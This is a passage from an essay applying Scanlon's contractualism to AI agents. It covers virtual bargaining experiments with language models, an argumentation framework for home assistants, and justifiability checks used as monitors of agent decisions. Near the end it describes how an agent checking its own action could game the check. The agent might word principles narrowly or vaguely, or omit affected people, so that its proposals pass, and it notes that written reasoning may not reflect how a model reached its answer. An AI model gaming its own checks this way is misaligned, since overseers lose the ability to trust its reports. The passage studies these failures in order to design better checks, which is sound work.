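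The argument about Hank has a different problem. Levine and colleagues suggest that his neighbour would consent to the plastic flower because the neighbour would benefit. That would be true in a real negotiation, where the neighbour could demand a share of the million dollars. But in the story Hank can spend the money however he likes, and if he keeps all of it, the neighbour gains nothing. Their argument supports replacing the flower *and* sharing the money, but the models were asked only whether Hank may replace the flower.

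The experiment shows that a developer can adjust how much computing a model uses to reason by changing its instructions, and that models can often recognise which stories call for more effort. This is useful to someone who already wants models to simulate bargains. Levine and colleagues say that future experiments should include a wider range of moral trade-offs and more realistic cases, and check whether the extra computing is what makes the answers more accurate. It would also help to get the correct answers from another source. Researchers could ask people in Chloe's position whether they would object, or have pairs of people negotiate over such cases and compare the terms with the ones a model predicts.

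### Is it a standard, a procedure or a check?

Levine and colleagues' standard is the agreement that ideal bargainers would reach. Their procedure is a set of methods that use fewer resources than working out that agreement directly, with a rule for choosing among them. Because the standard is one of mutual benefit, someone could accept the whole design and still reject Scanlon's account of wrongness.

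The virtual bargaining experiment instructs the model to treat the bargainers' conclusion as the moral answer and to ignore any earlier assumptions about rights or virtue. This gives the bargaining more authority than a justifiability check has, even though the model only outputs yes or no for an action that the story has already proposed. A developer could turn the simulation into a check by dropping the instruction, so that a predicted refusal from Chloe would only flag the action for review. The developer would also need to ask about a principle instead of a single case.

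### Objections from the June 2026 commentaries

Several commentators doubt that self-interested bargaining is the right standard. In *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar object that the psychological theory conflates contractualism with contractarianism, the usual name for the tradition of Hobbes and Gauthier. They argue that strategic self-interest cannot explain people's moral judgements about dealings between unequal parties, and that we also need principles of fairness and justification. For example, when the ten hours on the machine are divided, Chen gets three because Mark has the stronger bargaining position, and the calculation does not count that as unfair.

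Gabriel and Franklin suggest modifying the theory to centre on impartial deliberation. Their suggestion carries some weight because they also helped develop the AI proposal. One way to implement it would be to keep the Nash product but measure people's gains from a fair starting point instead of from what they would get if talks failed. Mark would then get no extra hours for having access to another machine. But someone would have to decide which starting point was fair, and bargaining theory can't settle that.

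Another commentary reports a direct test of Nash's solution as a moral standard. Respondents read about two outcomes that the solution recommends and judged whether each was moral. More than 80% called one outcome immoral, and "immoral" was also the most common answer for the other. The result is awkward for a theory that was supposed to describe how people make moral judgements, though two examples can't refute a moral standard and most people may be wrong.

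Another objection is that moral thinking is contractualist but does not work by simulating a bargain. If so, one argument for the AI design fails. Levine and colleagues argue that people often understand rules as rough versions of agreements, and that AI systems with similar methods would therefore interpret human rules better. In their example, people may understand that an "emergency vehicles only" sign lets through a doctor in an ordinary car, but not an ambulance driver on a social visit. If people reach that conclusion without imagining a negotiation, a system that simulates one may sometimes interpret the sign differently. The design could still work, because an AI system might do well with a method that people don't use.

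A more practical objection concerns the instructions for choosing between rules and bargaining, which tell the model to bargain when a case is unusual and the stakes are high. One commentator argues that people expect a standing rule to apply when failures of coordination would be very harmful, as in air traffic control, and that bargaining case by case there would be reckless. Others point out that people often stick to moral rules in life-and-death dilemmas. An agent that abandons a rule because the stakes are high does so when a wrong guess about other people's wishes could do the most damage. Developers could fix this by also requiring that other people are not relying on the agent to follow the rule, but then the assistant would probably have to leave Chloe's archive alone.

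In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues that the theory cannot easily explain many ordinary moral judgements, including those about animals and people not yet born. He adds that its supporters overstate how many judgements its rivals can't explain. The stories in the AI experiment don't favour the theory over utilitarianism, since a utilitarian could also easily explain the answers marked correct.

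### Comparing objections as arguments

In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) build on Scanlon's theory with home assistants and social robots in mind. They use ASPIC+, a formal system in which a program builds arguments from facts and rules, then works out which withstand attack by other arguments. Their version has three stages.

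1. **Generate reasons.** The designers supply a list of values, such as privacy and autonomy. For each person and each value, the framework records how strongly that person thinks a fact about the case promotes or violates the value.
2. **Filter them.** Each person has a threshold for each value. The framework drops any reason whose weight is below the threshold.
3. **Build and compare arguments.** Each remaining reason can support an argument for or against the proposed action. When two arguments have opposite conclusions, the one with the heavier reason defeats the other.

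The rules for building arguments allow only personal reasons, so nobody can object to an action just because it would physically harm someone else. The framework also treats the facts of the case as settled, so people's arguments differ only in their moral reasons.

In the worked example, a home assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette, and has to decide whether to tell another member of the household, perhaps the smoker's partner. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues set every threshold at 2 and give the reasons these weights:

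| | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The partner's privacy reason is below the threshold, so the framework drops it. The smoker's autonomy reason meets the threshold but has no effect, because under the rules only the person who would receive the information can appeal to autonomy. Two arguments remain. The smoker owns the information, is not the one receiving it and considers it sensitive, which is a reason of weight 3 against telling the partner. The partner could make better-informed choices with it, which is a reason of weight 2 in favour. The reason against has more weight, so the assistant keeps the secret. If the smoker had consented to the disclosure, a further rule would have cancelled the privacy argument.

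The framework never adds weights. If ten people in the house each had an autonomy reason of weight 2, the smoker's single reason of weight 3 would still defeat each of them. This is the strict one-against-one comparison that Scanlon has since given up. If the partner's reason also had a weight of 3, the two arguments would defeat each other and the framework would give no verdict. The assistant would then need a default, and keeping quiet would not be a neutral one because it is one of the options in dispute.

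### How close the framework comes to Scanlon

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues say that virtual bargaining closely mirrors the test of reasonable rejection, but one of their own examples suggests otherwise. In it, an autonomous car must either run over a pedestrian or swerve and get scratched. Under their framework, the pedestrian's reason easily defeats the owner's, so the car swerves. Scanlon would agree, since nobody could reasonably insist on a stranger's death to avoid a scratch.

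Suppose the owner and the pedestrian are self-interested and bargain over the same choice, and the car will carry straight on unless they agree. Swerving would benefit the pedestrian enormously but leave the owner slightly worse off, so the Nash product is negative unless the pedestrian pays for the scratch. Levine and colleagues could reply that the two would have agreed in advance on a rule for all such cases, because anyone may be a pedestrian one day. That gives the right answer here, but an owner who never walked anywhere would have much less reason to agree, whereas on Scanlon's view even that owner has to accept the scratch.

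The framework is closer to Scanlon than the bargaining design is, but it measures objections differently, using weights that reflect how strongly each person thinks a value is at stake for them. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues argue that the reasons are still generic, because anybody could appeal to values like privacy. But Scanlon's generic reasons do not vary with individual tastes, whereas under the framework an unusually secretive smoker has a stronger objection than an easy-going one in the same situation.

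The filter causes a more serious problem. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues say that people cannot reasonably reject a principle on grounds outside their own "value profile". If the partner has spent years being told that her opinions don't matter, and rates her own autonomy at 1, the framework would discard her reason before comparing it with any other. Scanlon's test protects people like her by asking what they *could* reasonably reject, and the filter removes that protection.

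Designers could avoid both problems by giving the same weight to everyone in the same position. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that in practice designers would usually assign the weights, or a system would infer them from context, so this would not be a large change. It would also partly address a weakness they admit, that people could exaggerate their preferences to manipulate the result. But the designers would then decide how much privacy matters compared with autonomy, which is most of what the people in the house disagree about.

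Putting weights on a single scale also requires comparisons between people. The verdict about the cigarette depends on the smoker's 3 being greater than the partner's 2, so it would be meaningless if they used the scale differently. Scanlon's theory needs such comparisons to determine whose objection is stronger, while Nash's product avoids them, at least until the cost is subtracted.

The framework also tests an action, whereas Scanlon tests principles. Under its rules, for example, a privacy concern about sensitive information counts against disclosing it. But the designers write these rules beforehand, and nobody in the example gets to object to them. The partner might care less about this cigarette than about living with an assistant that hides things from her. To include that objection, the designers would have to add it as a reason. They would also have to run the framework again for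 each alternative, such as encouraging the smoker to tell her, and find a way to compare the results.

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues take their standard from Scanlon and supply a procedure for applying it. The procedure suits a justifiability check quite well because it starts with a proposed action and identifies the objection that defeats it. It also records the arguments, so if the partner later learned of the secret, she could see that the assistant had given her autonomy a weight of 2 and say why that was too low.

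Marcos-Vidal and colleagues list three further limits: the framework gives a single verdict without letting people answer one another, it cannot identify a value that its designers left out, and the link between an argument's weight and reasonable rejection remains informal. Because working through every possible argument can take too much computing, they suggest having a language model supply only those relevant to the case.

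They have not tested the framework on people or on a working assistant. They chose the weights in the cigarette example themselves, so it illustrates the method but gives no evidence that the verdicts are good. A simple first test could give several design teams the same description of the household and have each write its own rules and weights. If one team's assistant kept the secret and another's revealed it, the verdict would depend more on the designers than on the two people in the house.

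## The objection that reasonable rejection is redundant or circular

In the cigarette example, the designers settled most of the question before their program compared any arguments, by deciding how much the smoker's privacy mattered. Critics of Scanlon's theory argue similarly that by the time we know someone could reasonably reject a principle, we already know what makes the act wrong. Suikkanen counted seventeen philosophers who made objections of this kind in the years after Scanlon's 1998 book. Some say that reasonable rejection explains nothing, some that it explains wrongness only by assuming it, and some that nobody needs it as a reason to behave well.

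### Does cruelty already explain the wrong?

The explanatory version grew out of Thomson's remark about torturing babies for fun. McNaughton and Rawling set it out roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a principle no one could reasonably reject forbids torturing people for fun.
2. Either that principle is basic, or further reasons support it, such as the victim's suffering.
3. If the principle is basic, torture is wrong because the principle forbids it.
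4. If further reasons support the principle, torture is wrong because of those reasons.
5. Either way, we gain nothing by adding that no one could reasonably reject the principle.

Thomson's (1990) objection is narrower than the word "redundant" suggests. She points out that people can agree about which acts are wrong and still disagree about why. She allows that Scanlon's principle is arguably a necessary truth, and doubts only that acts are wrong *because* they meet its condition. So her objection could be right even if Scanlon's criterion is accurate.

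Thomson develops the point with a case about consent. A tree has fallen on David, who is unconscious, and a doctor can see that he will live only if she cuts off his leg at once. According to Thomson, she may operate because of the facts about David that would lead him to consent. He will die without the operation, and nothing else about him, such as a deep commitment to Christian Science, outweighs that. His hypothetical consent is a by-product of those facts. A man who believed he had killed Cock Robin might consent to having his throat slit, but that would not make it permissible. And if the doctor shook David awake, he might be too confused or in too much pain to agree, but that would not make the operation wrong. Thomson suspects that reasonable rejection is also a by-product, and that here too "the reference to agreement can drop out".

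This argument is a stronger objection to theories that rely on what people would agree to than to Scanlon's. He asks what people have sufficient reason to reject, so he can accept that those reasons explain why an act is wrong. He can still defend the claim that reasons bear on wrongness through individuals' objections to general principles.

Stratton-Lake (2003), in *Scanlon, permissions, and redundancy*, gives the critics much the same answer that Scanlon gave Thomson, which is that Scanlon's theory is about what wrongness *is*, not about what makes acts wrong. Suppose a burst pipe has soaked the kitchen floor. The pipe explains why the floor is wet, but that doesn't make it redundant to say that being wet is being covered or soaked with water.

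But Stratton-Lake admits in *Scanlon, permissions, and redundancy* that another version of the objection survives this reply. Scanlon says that an act's wrongness is a reason not to do it. If being wrong means being ruled out by certain principles, then the fact that those principles rule out torture must be a reason not to torture, in addition to the cruelty. Critics can insist that the cruelty is the only reason. Stratton-Lake's remedy is for Scanlon to stop treating wrongness as a reason.

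McNaughton and Rawling don't think this helps. They argue that if wrongness is not itself a reason, then calling an act wrong can only mean reporting that there are sufficient moral reasons against it. Stratton-Lake told them that he had not gone that far, but they don't see how Scanlon can avoid this conclusion. On their view, saying that we have sufficient reason not to reject principles forbidding torture is then a long-winded way of saying that we have sufficient reason not to torture, "and the reasons are the same in both cases".

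That is true of torture, but not in general. In Suikkanen's example, a woman drives home drunk, meets nobody and does no damage. Other people could reject a principle permitting this because many of them would get hurt if drivers followed it. But nobody got hurt on this journey, so those injuries are not a reason against her drive. The example is weaker than he thinks, because she couldn't have known that the road would be empty, and the risk was already a reason not to drive.

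Scanlon's 2025 paper has a better example. Suppose a country has a well-established norm against using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and one person quietly uses a can of them. One can has a trivial effect, so its harm can't be what makes the act wrong. Everyone's reasons for wanting protection from the sun justify the norm, and it is wrong to break the norm. McNaughton and Rawling could answer that the real reason is that this person takes advantage of everyone else's restraint. But then we need to know why it is wrong to take advantage of people in a way they will never notice, and contractualism offers an explanation.

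Paletta (2014), in *The Structural Competence of Contractualism*, resists the argument in another way. He considers a man who sleeps with his best friend's fiancée. The disloyalty and the pain seem to explain why this is wrong without any appeal to reasonable rejection. But if betraying a friend were the only way to prevent a terrorist attack, it might be justifiable even though it was just as disloyal and painful. So whether a betrayal is wrong depends on how the disloyalty and pain compare with the objections on the other side. Paletta is right about this, but a follower of Ross also makes such comparisons, without mentioning rejection. Paletta would need a further argument to show that the comparison has to be Scanlon's, in which every objection belongs to somebody and the general effects of a principle count.

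Stratton-Lake's distinction remains the best answer to the explanatory version of the objection. But in 2004 Scanlon changed his position and again counted rejectability among the things that make acts wrong, which is the claim the objection targets. He can use Stratton-Lake's answer again for the distinct sense of wrongness he has defended since then, but not for a claim about moral wrongness as such.

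### Are the objections moral from the start?

The charge of circularity begins earlier, when people work out what objections they have.

1. An explanation of wrongness fails if it relies on judgements about what is right and wrong.
2. To find out whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we have to identify that person's objection and decide how strong it is.
3. The most natural objections are that a principle is unfair or permits cruelty, and we decide how strong they are by consulting the moral opinions we already have.
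4. So the explanation relies on judgements about right and wrong.

Part of the reply is that Scanlon admits only personal objections, which excludes some plainly moral complaints, such as that a principle leads to vast inequalities of wealth. In *Saving Scanlon*, Ridge (2001) thinks critics have overlooked this restriction and that it refutes their standard worry. But a victim's complaint that "you are being cruel to me" is both personal and moral, so the restriction isn't enough by itself.

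Suikkanen therefore treats cruelty separately. It is what Bernard Williams called a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates an act. Williams argued that nobody can learn when to apply such a concept without also adopting its evaluation. Suikkanen answers that people comparing principles need only the descriptive part. Cruel acts cause severe physical or psychological damage, and hardly anyone ever has a strong enough reason to justify that. On his view, cruelty counts against an act because we can't justify such damage.

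This is a poor description of cruelty. Surgeons cause severe damage without being cruel, and teasing a lonely child is cruel even if the child soon gets over it. But Suikkanen doesn't really need a description of cruelty. The victim only has to describe what is happening to her, for example that a man is causing her agony because he likes to watch. That gives her a very strong reason to reject a principle permitting his conduct, whatever we call it.

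Unfairness is a harder case. Suikkanen divides a complaint about discrimination into the concrete effects on the person's life and the fact that someone treated her by a different standard. But a hospital treats a patient with a sore knee by a different standard from one with a heart attack, and the patient with the sore knee has no complaint. She would have one if there were no good reason for the difference. Her complaint would therefore depend on a judgement about good reasons, which is close to a judgement about right and wrong, though not the same.

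Even if the objections have no moral content, someone still has to decide which is stronger. The Rescue Principle doesn't specify how large a sacrifice counts as moderate, and critics suspect that we decide this by asking how much we already think people owe to strangers. Suikkanen replies that our gut feelings about which acts are wrong are separate from our intuitions about what each of us has reason to avoid in our own life, such as pain, isolation or never having an evening free. Contractualism uses the intuitions about our own lives to test the gut feelings.

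We can also correct our intuitions about our own lives. People may object that a demanding duty to help others would leave them no life of their own, but Suikkanen answers that taxes and fire departments provide a great deal of help without constantly interrupting anybody. He also thinks we can criticise people for inconsistency. Someone who treats a small inconvenience to herself as a serious objection has to treat the same inconvenience to somebody else as seriously.

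These replies help us judge how bad a burden is for the person who bears it, but they help less in deciding whose burden should settle the matter. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that if principles pass Scanlon's test because they share some feature, that feature is the real moral standard and the test is only a way to detect it. Paletta denies that they share one. A judge may put family first at home but not in court, because other people need different things from someone who is deciding their case. Paletta is probably right that no formula covers both situations, but a moral judgement need not follow a formula.

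Scanlon looked for some reassurance on this point in his 2025 paper. One example is a principle that lets people keep their organs even when someone else would gain more years of life from them. Anyone might be the donor or the recipient, so we could ask one woman, thinking only of herself, whether she would rather be sure of keeping her own organs or be able to claim other people's. If her prudential answer also settled whether people could reasonably reject the principle, we would not need a moral judgement to settle it.

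Scanlon concludes that a person's preference for being able to claim organs may not settle whether she can reasonably reject the principle. She might have good enough reason to choose either way, but her choice would be for herself, whereas rejecting the principle would take away an option that other people have good reason to want. Scanlon leaves open whether the judgement about whose reasons are sufficient is only a judgement about reasons.

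Scanlon also admits that it seems obvious that people may keep their organs, but much less obvious how the reasons for security compare with the reasons of those who need a transplant. An explanation can be less certain than what it explains, as is often the case in science, but here the difference raises the suspicion that we are working out how the reasons compare from a verdict we already hold. Scanlon replies that if it is just a moral fact that people may keep their organs, we need to ask why someone dying for lack of a kidney should accept it. This is a fair question to put to his critics, but it doesn't remove the suspicion.

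### What circularity would spoil

So far the critics and most defenders have accepted the first premise, that an explanation of wrongness fails if it relies on moral judgements. Scanlon questions this premise, arguing that whether circularity is a fault depends on what the explanation is for.

An argument can't help us decide whether an act is wrong if it assumes the answer, but it can appeal to other moral ideas. For example, "You promised" is a good explanation of why Ruth should get out of bed, even though promising is a moral notion.

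An account of what people are thinking about when they think about right and wrong is less complete if it uses some moral ideas, but Scanlon doesn't regard that as a fatal flaw.

An explanation of why anyone should care about right and wrong can't end with a moral idea. Suppose the patient who needs a kidney asks why she should accept that others may keep theirs. Telling her that they have a right to keep them doesn't help, because she is asking what it means to have a right and why it should matter to her.

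Contractualism has some moral content, because it requires us to take everyone's reasons into account and to treat similar reasons as equally important. Scanlon says this does not undermine the theory, because his reason for caring about justifiability is that it is an appealing way to live with other people, not that they are morally entitled to it. We can tell the patient that we took her reasons as seriously as anybody else's.

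This is a good defence of treating people's reasons equally, but it is less convincing about the final comparison. If our only ground for calling the patient's objection insufficient is that people don't owe one another that much, then we have answered her question about why she should accept a moral limit by restating the limit. Scanlon needs some comparisons we can make without already having a view about what people owe. Torture provides one, since almost anyone can see that agony is worse than missing some fun. But he concedes that deciding which reasons are *relevant* is broadly a moral question, which leaves fewer such comparisons.

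### Does anyone need another reason?

The motivational version grants that the theory might explain something and denies that it gives anyone a reason they lacked.

1. The pain of the victim is reason enough not to torture anyone.
2. Someone who already has enough reason not to do something does not need another.
3. So nobody needs the reason that they could not justify torture to others.

The conclusion that reasonable rejection is redundant is true in one sense, but harmless. The reason to be able to justify ourselves can exist alongside more particular reasons, even when those are already sufficient, just as the general reason to avoid breaches of etiquette can.

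Ridge tried to show more than this in a later paper, which Suikkanen reconstructs with some sympathy. The victim's pain gives *her* a reason to want the torture to stop. But the torturer doesn't feel it, so we need to explain how her reason gives him one. Ridge argues that it does because he has a reason to be able to justify what he does to her. If so, justifiability isn't redundant, because without it her pain would give him no reason to stop.

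Suikkanen sees that there may be a simpler way to explain the torturer's reason to stop. Everyone seems to have some reason to reduce the suffering in the world, and the torturer could do so very easily by stopping. But Suikkanen suggests that this reason is surprisingly weak, since it is rational to give money to a charity that fights torture, but at least as rational to spend it on a film. Our reason not to torture anyone is clearly much stronger.

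But an obvious candidate for the stronger reason is that the torturer would be hurting someone himself, which he can see without thinking about justification. The argument also fits badly with Thomson's original example. A baby can't ask for a justification or assess one, and it would be odd if its pain therefore gave the torturer a weaker reason not to hurt it. Suikkanen suggests we could imagine a trustee asking on the baby's behalf, but the pain seems to matter whether or not we imagine one.

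Contractualists would do better to concede the point about torture and look at acts that do little harm by themselves. Someone who uses a forbidden spray can has almost no reason to think about the damage it does, but has a real reason to think about what to say to the neighbours who gave theirs up. Suikkanen adds the example of failed attempts. Someone who shoots at a rival and misses has injured no one, but could hardly justify the attempt.

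### A second look at 1,000 decisions

Redundancy is a more serious charge against an account of wrongness than against a justifiability check. If an act's cruelty already explains why it is wrong, and reasonable rejection adds nothing to that explanation, then the account has explained nothing. But a check can repeat the verdict of a sound decision without doing any harm beyond taking a little time. In the same way, a bookkeeper may add a column of figures from the top and then again from the bottom. The second total usually matches the first and doesn't explain it, but it is worth having because she is unlikely to make the same mistake in both directions.

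The value of a check therefore depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the judgement it is checking. In an invented example, an AI agent makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. One check tends to make different mistakes from the agent, and another misses the same kinds of problem that the agent misses. Each check wrongly flags 45 of the 900 good decisions.

| | Different mistakes | Shared blind spots |
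|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions caught | 60 | 10 |
| Good decisions flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Flags that are correct | 60 of 105 (57%) | 10 of 55 (18%) |
| Wrong decisions among those passed | 40 of 895 (4.5%) | 90 of 945 (9.5%) |

If people review every flag, they read fewer than two cases for each error they find when the check makes different mistakes, and more than five when it has shared blind spots. A check with shared blind spots is therefore not much better than picking decisions at random, since 55 random decisions would contain five or six errors on average.

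If a flag works as a veto, the check that makes different mistakes stops 60 wrong decisions and 45 good ones. It is worth using if the benefit of stopping a wrong decision is more than three-quarters of the harm of stopping a good one. With shared blind spots, the benefit would have to be more than four and a half times the harm.

Overall accuracy doesn't show most of this. The two checks classify 91.5% and 86.5% of the decisions correctly, while a check that never flagged anything would get 90% right.

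A check that mostly repeats the agent's judgement can also do harm by reassuring people. Before any check, one decision in ten is wrong. If the check shares the agent's blind spots, nearly one in ten of the decisions that pass it are still wrong. A developer who took each pass as confirmation might supervise the agent less without good reason.

### Where the two judgements could come apart

A check is fully independent in this sense only if the agent's making a mistake doesn't make the check more likely to fail. Few checks could meet that standard, but a useful check only has to do reasonably well on the decisions the agent gets wrong.

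A check that relies on the same information as the assistant can repeat the assistant's mistakes. Suppose Mark's assistant believes that Dr. Chen's restricted folder contains only machine logs, when it also contains patients' records. If the check relies on this belief, it will find that nobody has much of an objection. It would be better for the check to read the folder's label and settings directly.

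The check also needs the assistant's reasons for opening the file. It doesn't need the assistant's opinion that Chen won't mind, and developers could leave that opinion out so that the check has to assess this independently.

A harder problem arises when the same model makes the decision and compares the objections to it. If it attaches too little importance to privacy the first time, it may well do so again the second. Using a different model might help, but two models trained on similar text could undervalue the same things. Different instructions can change a model's verdict, as they did when DeepSeek R1 considered Chloe's archive, so a second look can disagree with the first, but it won't necessarily be better.

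Asking a different question may be the most promising way to get different mistakes, and Suikkanen's two sets of intuitions are useful for this. "May the assistant open this file?" is a question about people's moral opinions, while "What would it be like to keep files on a drive where assistants do this?" is about what they want in their own lives. Someone could be wrong about one and right about the other.

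If we judge the strength of objections by consulting the verdict we already hold, as critics of Scanlon suspect, the check will return that verdict. This is difficult to settle as a point about the nature of morality, but developers can test for it in a model. They could use the check to rate the strength of a file owner's objection to an assistant using the data for a children's hospital, and then to its using the same data for a cigarette company's advertising. The hospital has a better reason for using the file, and that may change the final result. But if the effects on the owner are the same, so is the owner's burden. If the check rates that burden as smaller whenever the project is more appealing, it is not judging the burden separately.

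The check can use moral words without being circular in a way that matters, because nobody is relying on it to explain what wrongness is. It can therefore record that Chen would find something unfair. But it shouldn't accept "that would be wrong" as his objection, because the model would then be attributing its own first verdict to him. For the same reason, the check should specify what he would find unfair. Scanlon excludes wrongness from the grounds for rejecting a principle because he is trying to explain wrongness, while a developer has reason to exclude it to keep the check separate from the decision.

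### Whether a list of objections adds anything

When the assistant lists people's objections, it can't include facts it doesn't have. If it doesn't know that Chen's samples will spoil unless he uses the sequencing machine this week, it will leave them off the list. Making the list can still lead the assistant to use facts it had ignored, such as Chen's booking.

The list can also lead to new facts, as Thomson's example shows. A doctor who asks only whether an operation would save David has no reason to look in his wallet. If she asks what he might object to, she has a reason to look, and may find a card saying he is a Christian Scientist. Thomson would say his faith is what counts against operating and his hypothetical refusal adds nothing. That may be so, but the doctor would have found out about his faith by wondering whether he would refuse.

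Comparing the objections may lead to a different conclusion even when there is nothing more to find out. In a later introduction to contractualism, Suikkanen describes a reply to the redundancy objection. On this reply, we need the theory to get from everyone's separate objections to what someone has most reason to do, since this isn't always obvious before we compare them. For example, an agent might know how a new rota affects each of forty nurses but notice only that the average shift gets shorter. If it went through their objections one at a time, it would notice that one nurse now works every weekend.

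A simpler check might find Chen too. Developers could tell the model to review its decision for mistakes, without mentioning objections. Suppose, again with invented figures, that this catches 50 of the 100 wrong decisions, and that a justifiability check catches 60, including 45 of the same ones. Adding the justifiability check then catches 15 more, for a total of 65. Whether those 15 are worth the extra false alarms depends partly on which decisions they are. They may be worth a good deal if most of them harm people like Chen, whom neither the user nor the agent was thinking about.

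To count such mistakes, developers need to know which decisions were wrong. They can't find out by asking what people could reasonably reject, because a justifiability check would then do well simply by being scored against the same test. They need judgements from people who assessed the cases by other means, preferably including some of those affected and some who think Scanlon is mistaken.

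## When the test gives no clear answer or can be argued around

People who assess the same case carefully may still disagree about whose objection is stronger. Suppose Dr. Chen and Mark both need the sequencing machine in the second week of March. Chen's samples will lose some quality if he waits, and one of Mark's students will have to finish her thesis later if Mark does. Three colleagues discuss it for an hour. One sides with Chen, one sides with Mark and one can't decide. There may be no fact about whose objection is stronger, or there may be one that nobody can discover, or one that the colleagues could discover only with more work than a week on the machine is worth.

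An unclear case is different from a tie. If the two objections were exactly equal, making Chen's loss slightly worse would settle the matter in his favour. In an unclear case it usually wouldn't. The undecided colleague could learn that Chen would lose one more sample than she had thought and still be undecided.

### Gaps, hidden facts and the cost of looking

In his 2025 paper, Scanlon warns against assuming that every question of right and wrong has a determinate answer. On his view, facts about wrongness depend on facts about which reasons are sufficient, and as far as anyone can tell, the facts about reasons are incomplete. He also needs less precision than a utilitarian, who has to measure everyone's gains and losses on a single scale to add up welfare, because he needs only yes-or-no answers about whether one reason is sufficient given certain others.

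If careful people find a question unclear, an account that leaves it open may be describing it correctly. A gap is more of a problem where the verdict seems obvious, such as the verdict that people may keep their own organs. Scanlon replies that contractualism forces us to state the reasons behind such verdicts and defend the importance we give them. He suggests that if the balance then turns out less clear than we would like, "the fault does not lie with contractualism". This reply is persuasive when people have never examined the reasons behind a verdict, but less so when they have and the balance is still unclear.

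Further thought can sometimes make a comparison clearer. Someone who imagines being able to claim other people's organs may picture many extra years of life. Scanlon points out that under such a principle she could keep a new organ only until someone else would benefit from it more. This greatly weakens her reason for wanting the principle. He thinks it makes the reason insufficient, though he allows that others may disagree.

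A criterion of wrongness can be accurate even if nobody can discover the facts needed to apply it. Undiscoverable facts are more of a problem for Scanlon's explanation of why wrongness matters, because we can't offer other people a justification that nobody can find. A utilitarian can accept that people will often never know which act was best. Scanlon can accept that in some cases nobody can tell whether an act is justifiable, but if most cases were like that, we couldn't achieve his ideal of living on justifiable terms.

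Suikkanen reports an objection from the philosopher Thomas Pogge that imagining all the standpoints a principle would create demands too much knowledge. To assess a principle about moving bookings, we would need to know how it affects everyone who uses the machine, maintains it or waits for its results, and then do the same for each alternative. Scanlon's restriction to generic reasons makes this easier, since 300 people may occupy only five or six positions. But we still have to know which positions there are, and we are most likely to miss the unusual ones.

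Pogge's objection is much stronger against a decision procedure than against an account of wrongness, for the reason Bales gave in defence of utilitarianism. Someone will use the machine in March whether or not anyone has worked out who should. If there is no fact about who should, more deliberation is a waste of time, and the laboratory should follow a fair practice such as letting the earlier booking stand. If there is a fact, a few more questions might reveal it. People usually can't tell which situation they are in, so it is sensible to ask those questions and then follow the practice if the answers don't settle the matter.

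A justifiability check can also report that a case is unclear and send it to a person. This is useful if the person can do something the check could not, such as phoning Chen or looking at the samples. It is also useful if there is nothing left to find out, but then the reviewer is making a choice, so she needs the authority to make it and should have no stake in the result. The check should report why the case is unclear, so that the reviewer knows whether to ask Chen about something nobody has recorded, such as whether the samples will keep, or to decide between two losses that are known and serious.

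An "unclear" result stops being useful if it is too common. A laboratory manager can look into six unclear cases a week. If she receives 120, she will probably start approving them without reading them.

### One booking, three principles

When an agent checks its own proposed action, it might describe its principle in a way that makes objections seem weak, leave out someone the action affects, or record a serious loss as an inconvenience. It could do this without intending to deceive. If developers reward an agent for finishing tasks, training may favour whatever wording gets its proposals through.

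Suppose Mark's assistant again proposes to take Chen's week on the machine, the second week of March, so Mark can finish sooner. Chen is away at a conference and hasn't answered an email Mark sent two days ago. The next free week is three weeks later. Here are three principles that would permit the move.

| Principle | Strongest objection | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant may move a colleague's booking whenever its user would finish sooner. | Nobody could rely on a booking. | Flag |
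| An assistant may rearrange a shared calendar to make good use of equipment. | People would sometimes have to check the calendar again. | Pass |
| An assistant may move a booking for the second week of March if its holder is at a conference, has not answered an email for two days and can have the machine three weeks later. | One person has to wait three weeks. | Pass |

The assistant would do the same thing to the same people under each principle. The second principle is so vague that readers can easily forget anyone has a booking to lose. Someone could use the third to take advantage of the weight contractualism gives to principles' general effects, because a principle that covers fewer cases does less to weaken people's ability to rely on their bookings. With enough detail, the third principle would cover only one week in one laboratory, and only Chen's own loss would count against it.

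Developers can't solve this by banning detail. Ruth needs a detailed principle to explain why she may break her promise when she finds a neighbour collapsed on the path. Scanlon's remark about Kant suggests a better approach. On his reading, Kant asks us to imagine everyone accepting a maxim, not everyone performing the same act. A maxim is a claim that certain reasons are good enough for acting in some way. There would be a traffic jam if everybody drove through Harvard Square at five o'clock every Wednesday morning, but there is no problem if everybody accepts that convenience is a good enough reason to drive there.

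So the principle should state the assistant's reason for moving the booking, which is that Mark would finish sooner. Developers can test whether another detail belongs in the principle by changing that detail and running the assistant again. If the assistant would have taken the week even with Chen at his desk, the conference was not part of its reason and should be left out.

A detail that passes this test may still make the principle worse. Suppose the assistant moves bookings only when their holders are away, because people who are away don't complain. The conference is then part of its reason, but anyone who travels for work could object to losing bookings for that reason.

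Even if Chen had no strong objection to the principle about the second week of March, he could still reasonably reject letting assistants write such narrow principles at all. Each one might affect hardly anybody, but the people in the laboratory would be living under thousands of them, and an assistant could take anyone's week whenever it found a description that fitted few other cases.

An assistant could distort the comparison by omitting facts as well as by changing the description. It might leave out a clinic that is waiting for Chen's results, or record "a delay of three weeks" without mentioning that the samples will deteriorate. Developers could make omissions harder by listing the positions to consider for each kind of action and letting the people affected add to the list. They could also run the check on several accurate descriptions of the same proposal and have it report the case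 as unclear if the result changes.

### Whether written reasons explain a model's answers

An assistant's written reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer, so simply reading them is not enough. Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the written steps. If the model reaches its answer directly from the prompt, the steps can look plausible without representing how it got there. Comparing a model's reasons with people's does not solve the problem. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the moral reasons that each expresses, and does not treat even a match as evidence that the reasons caused the model's answer.

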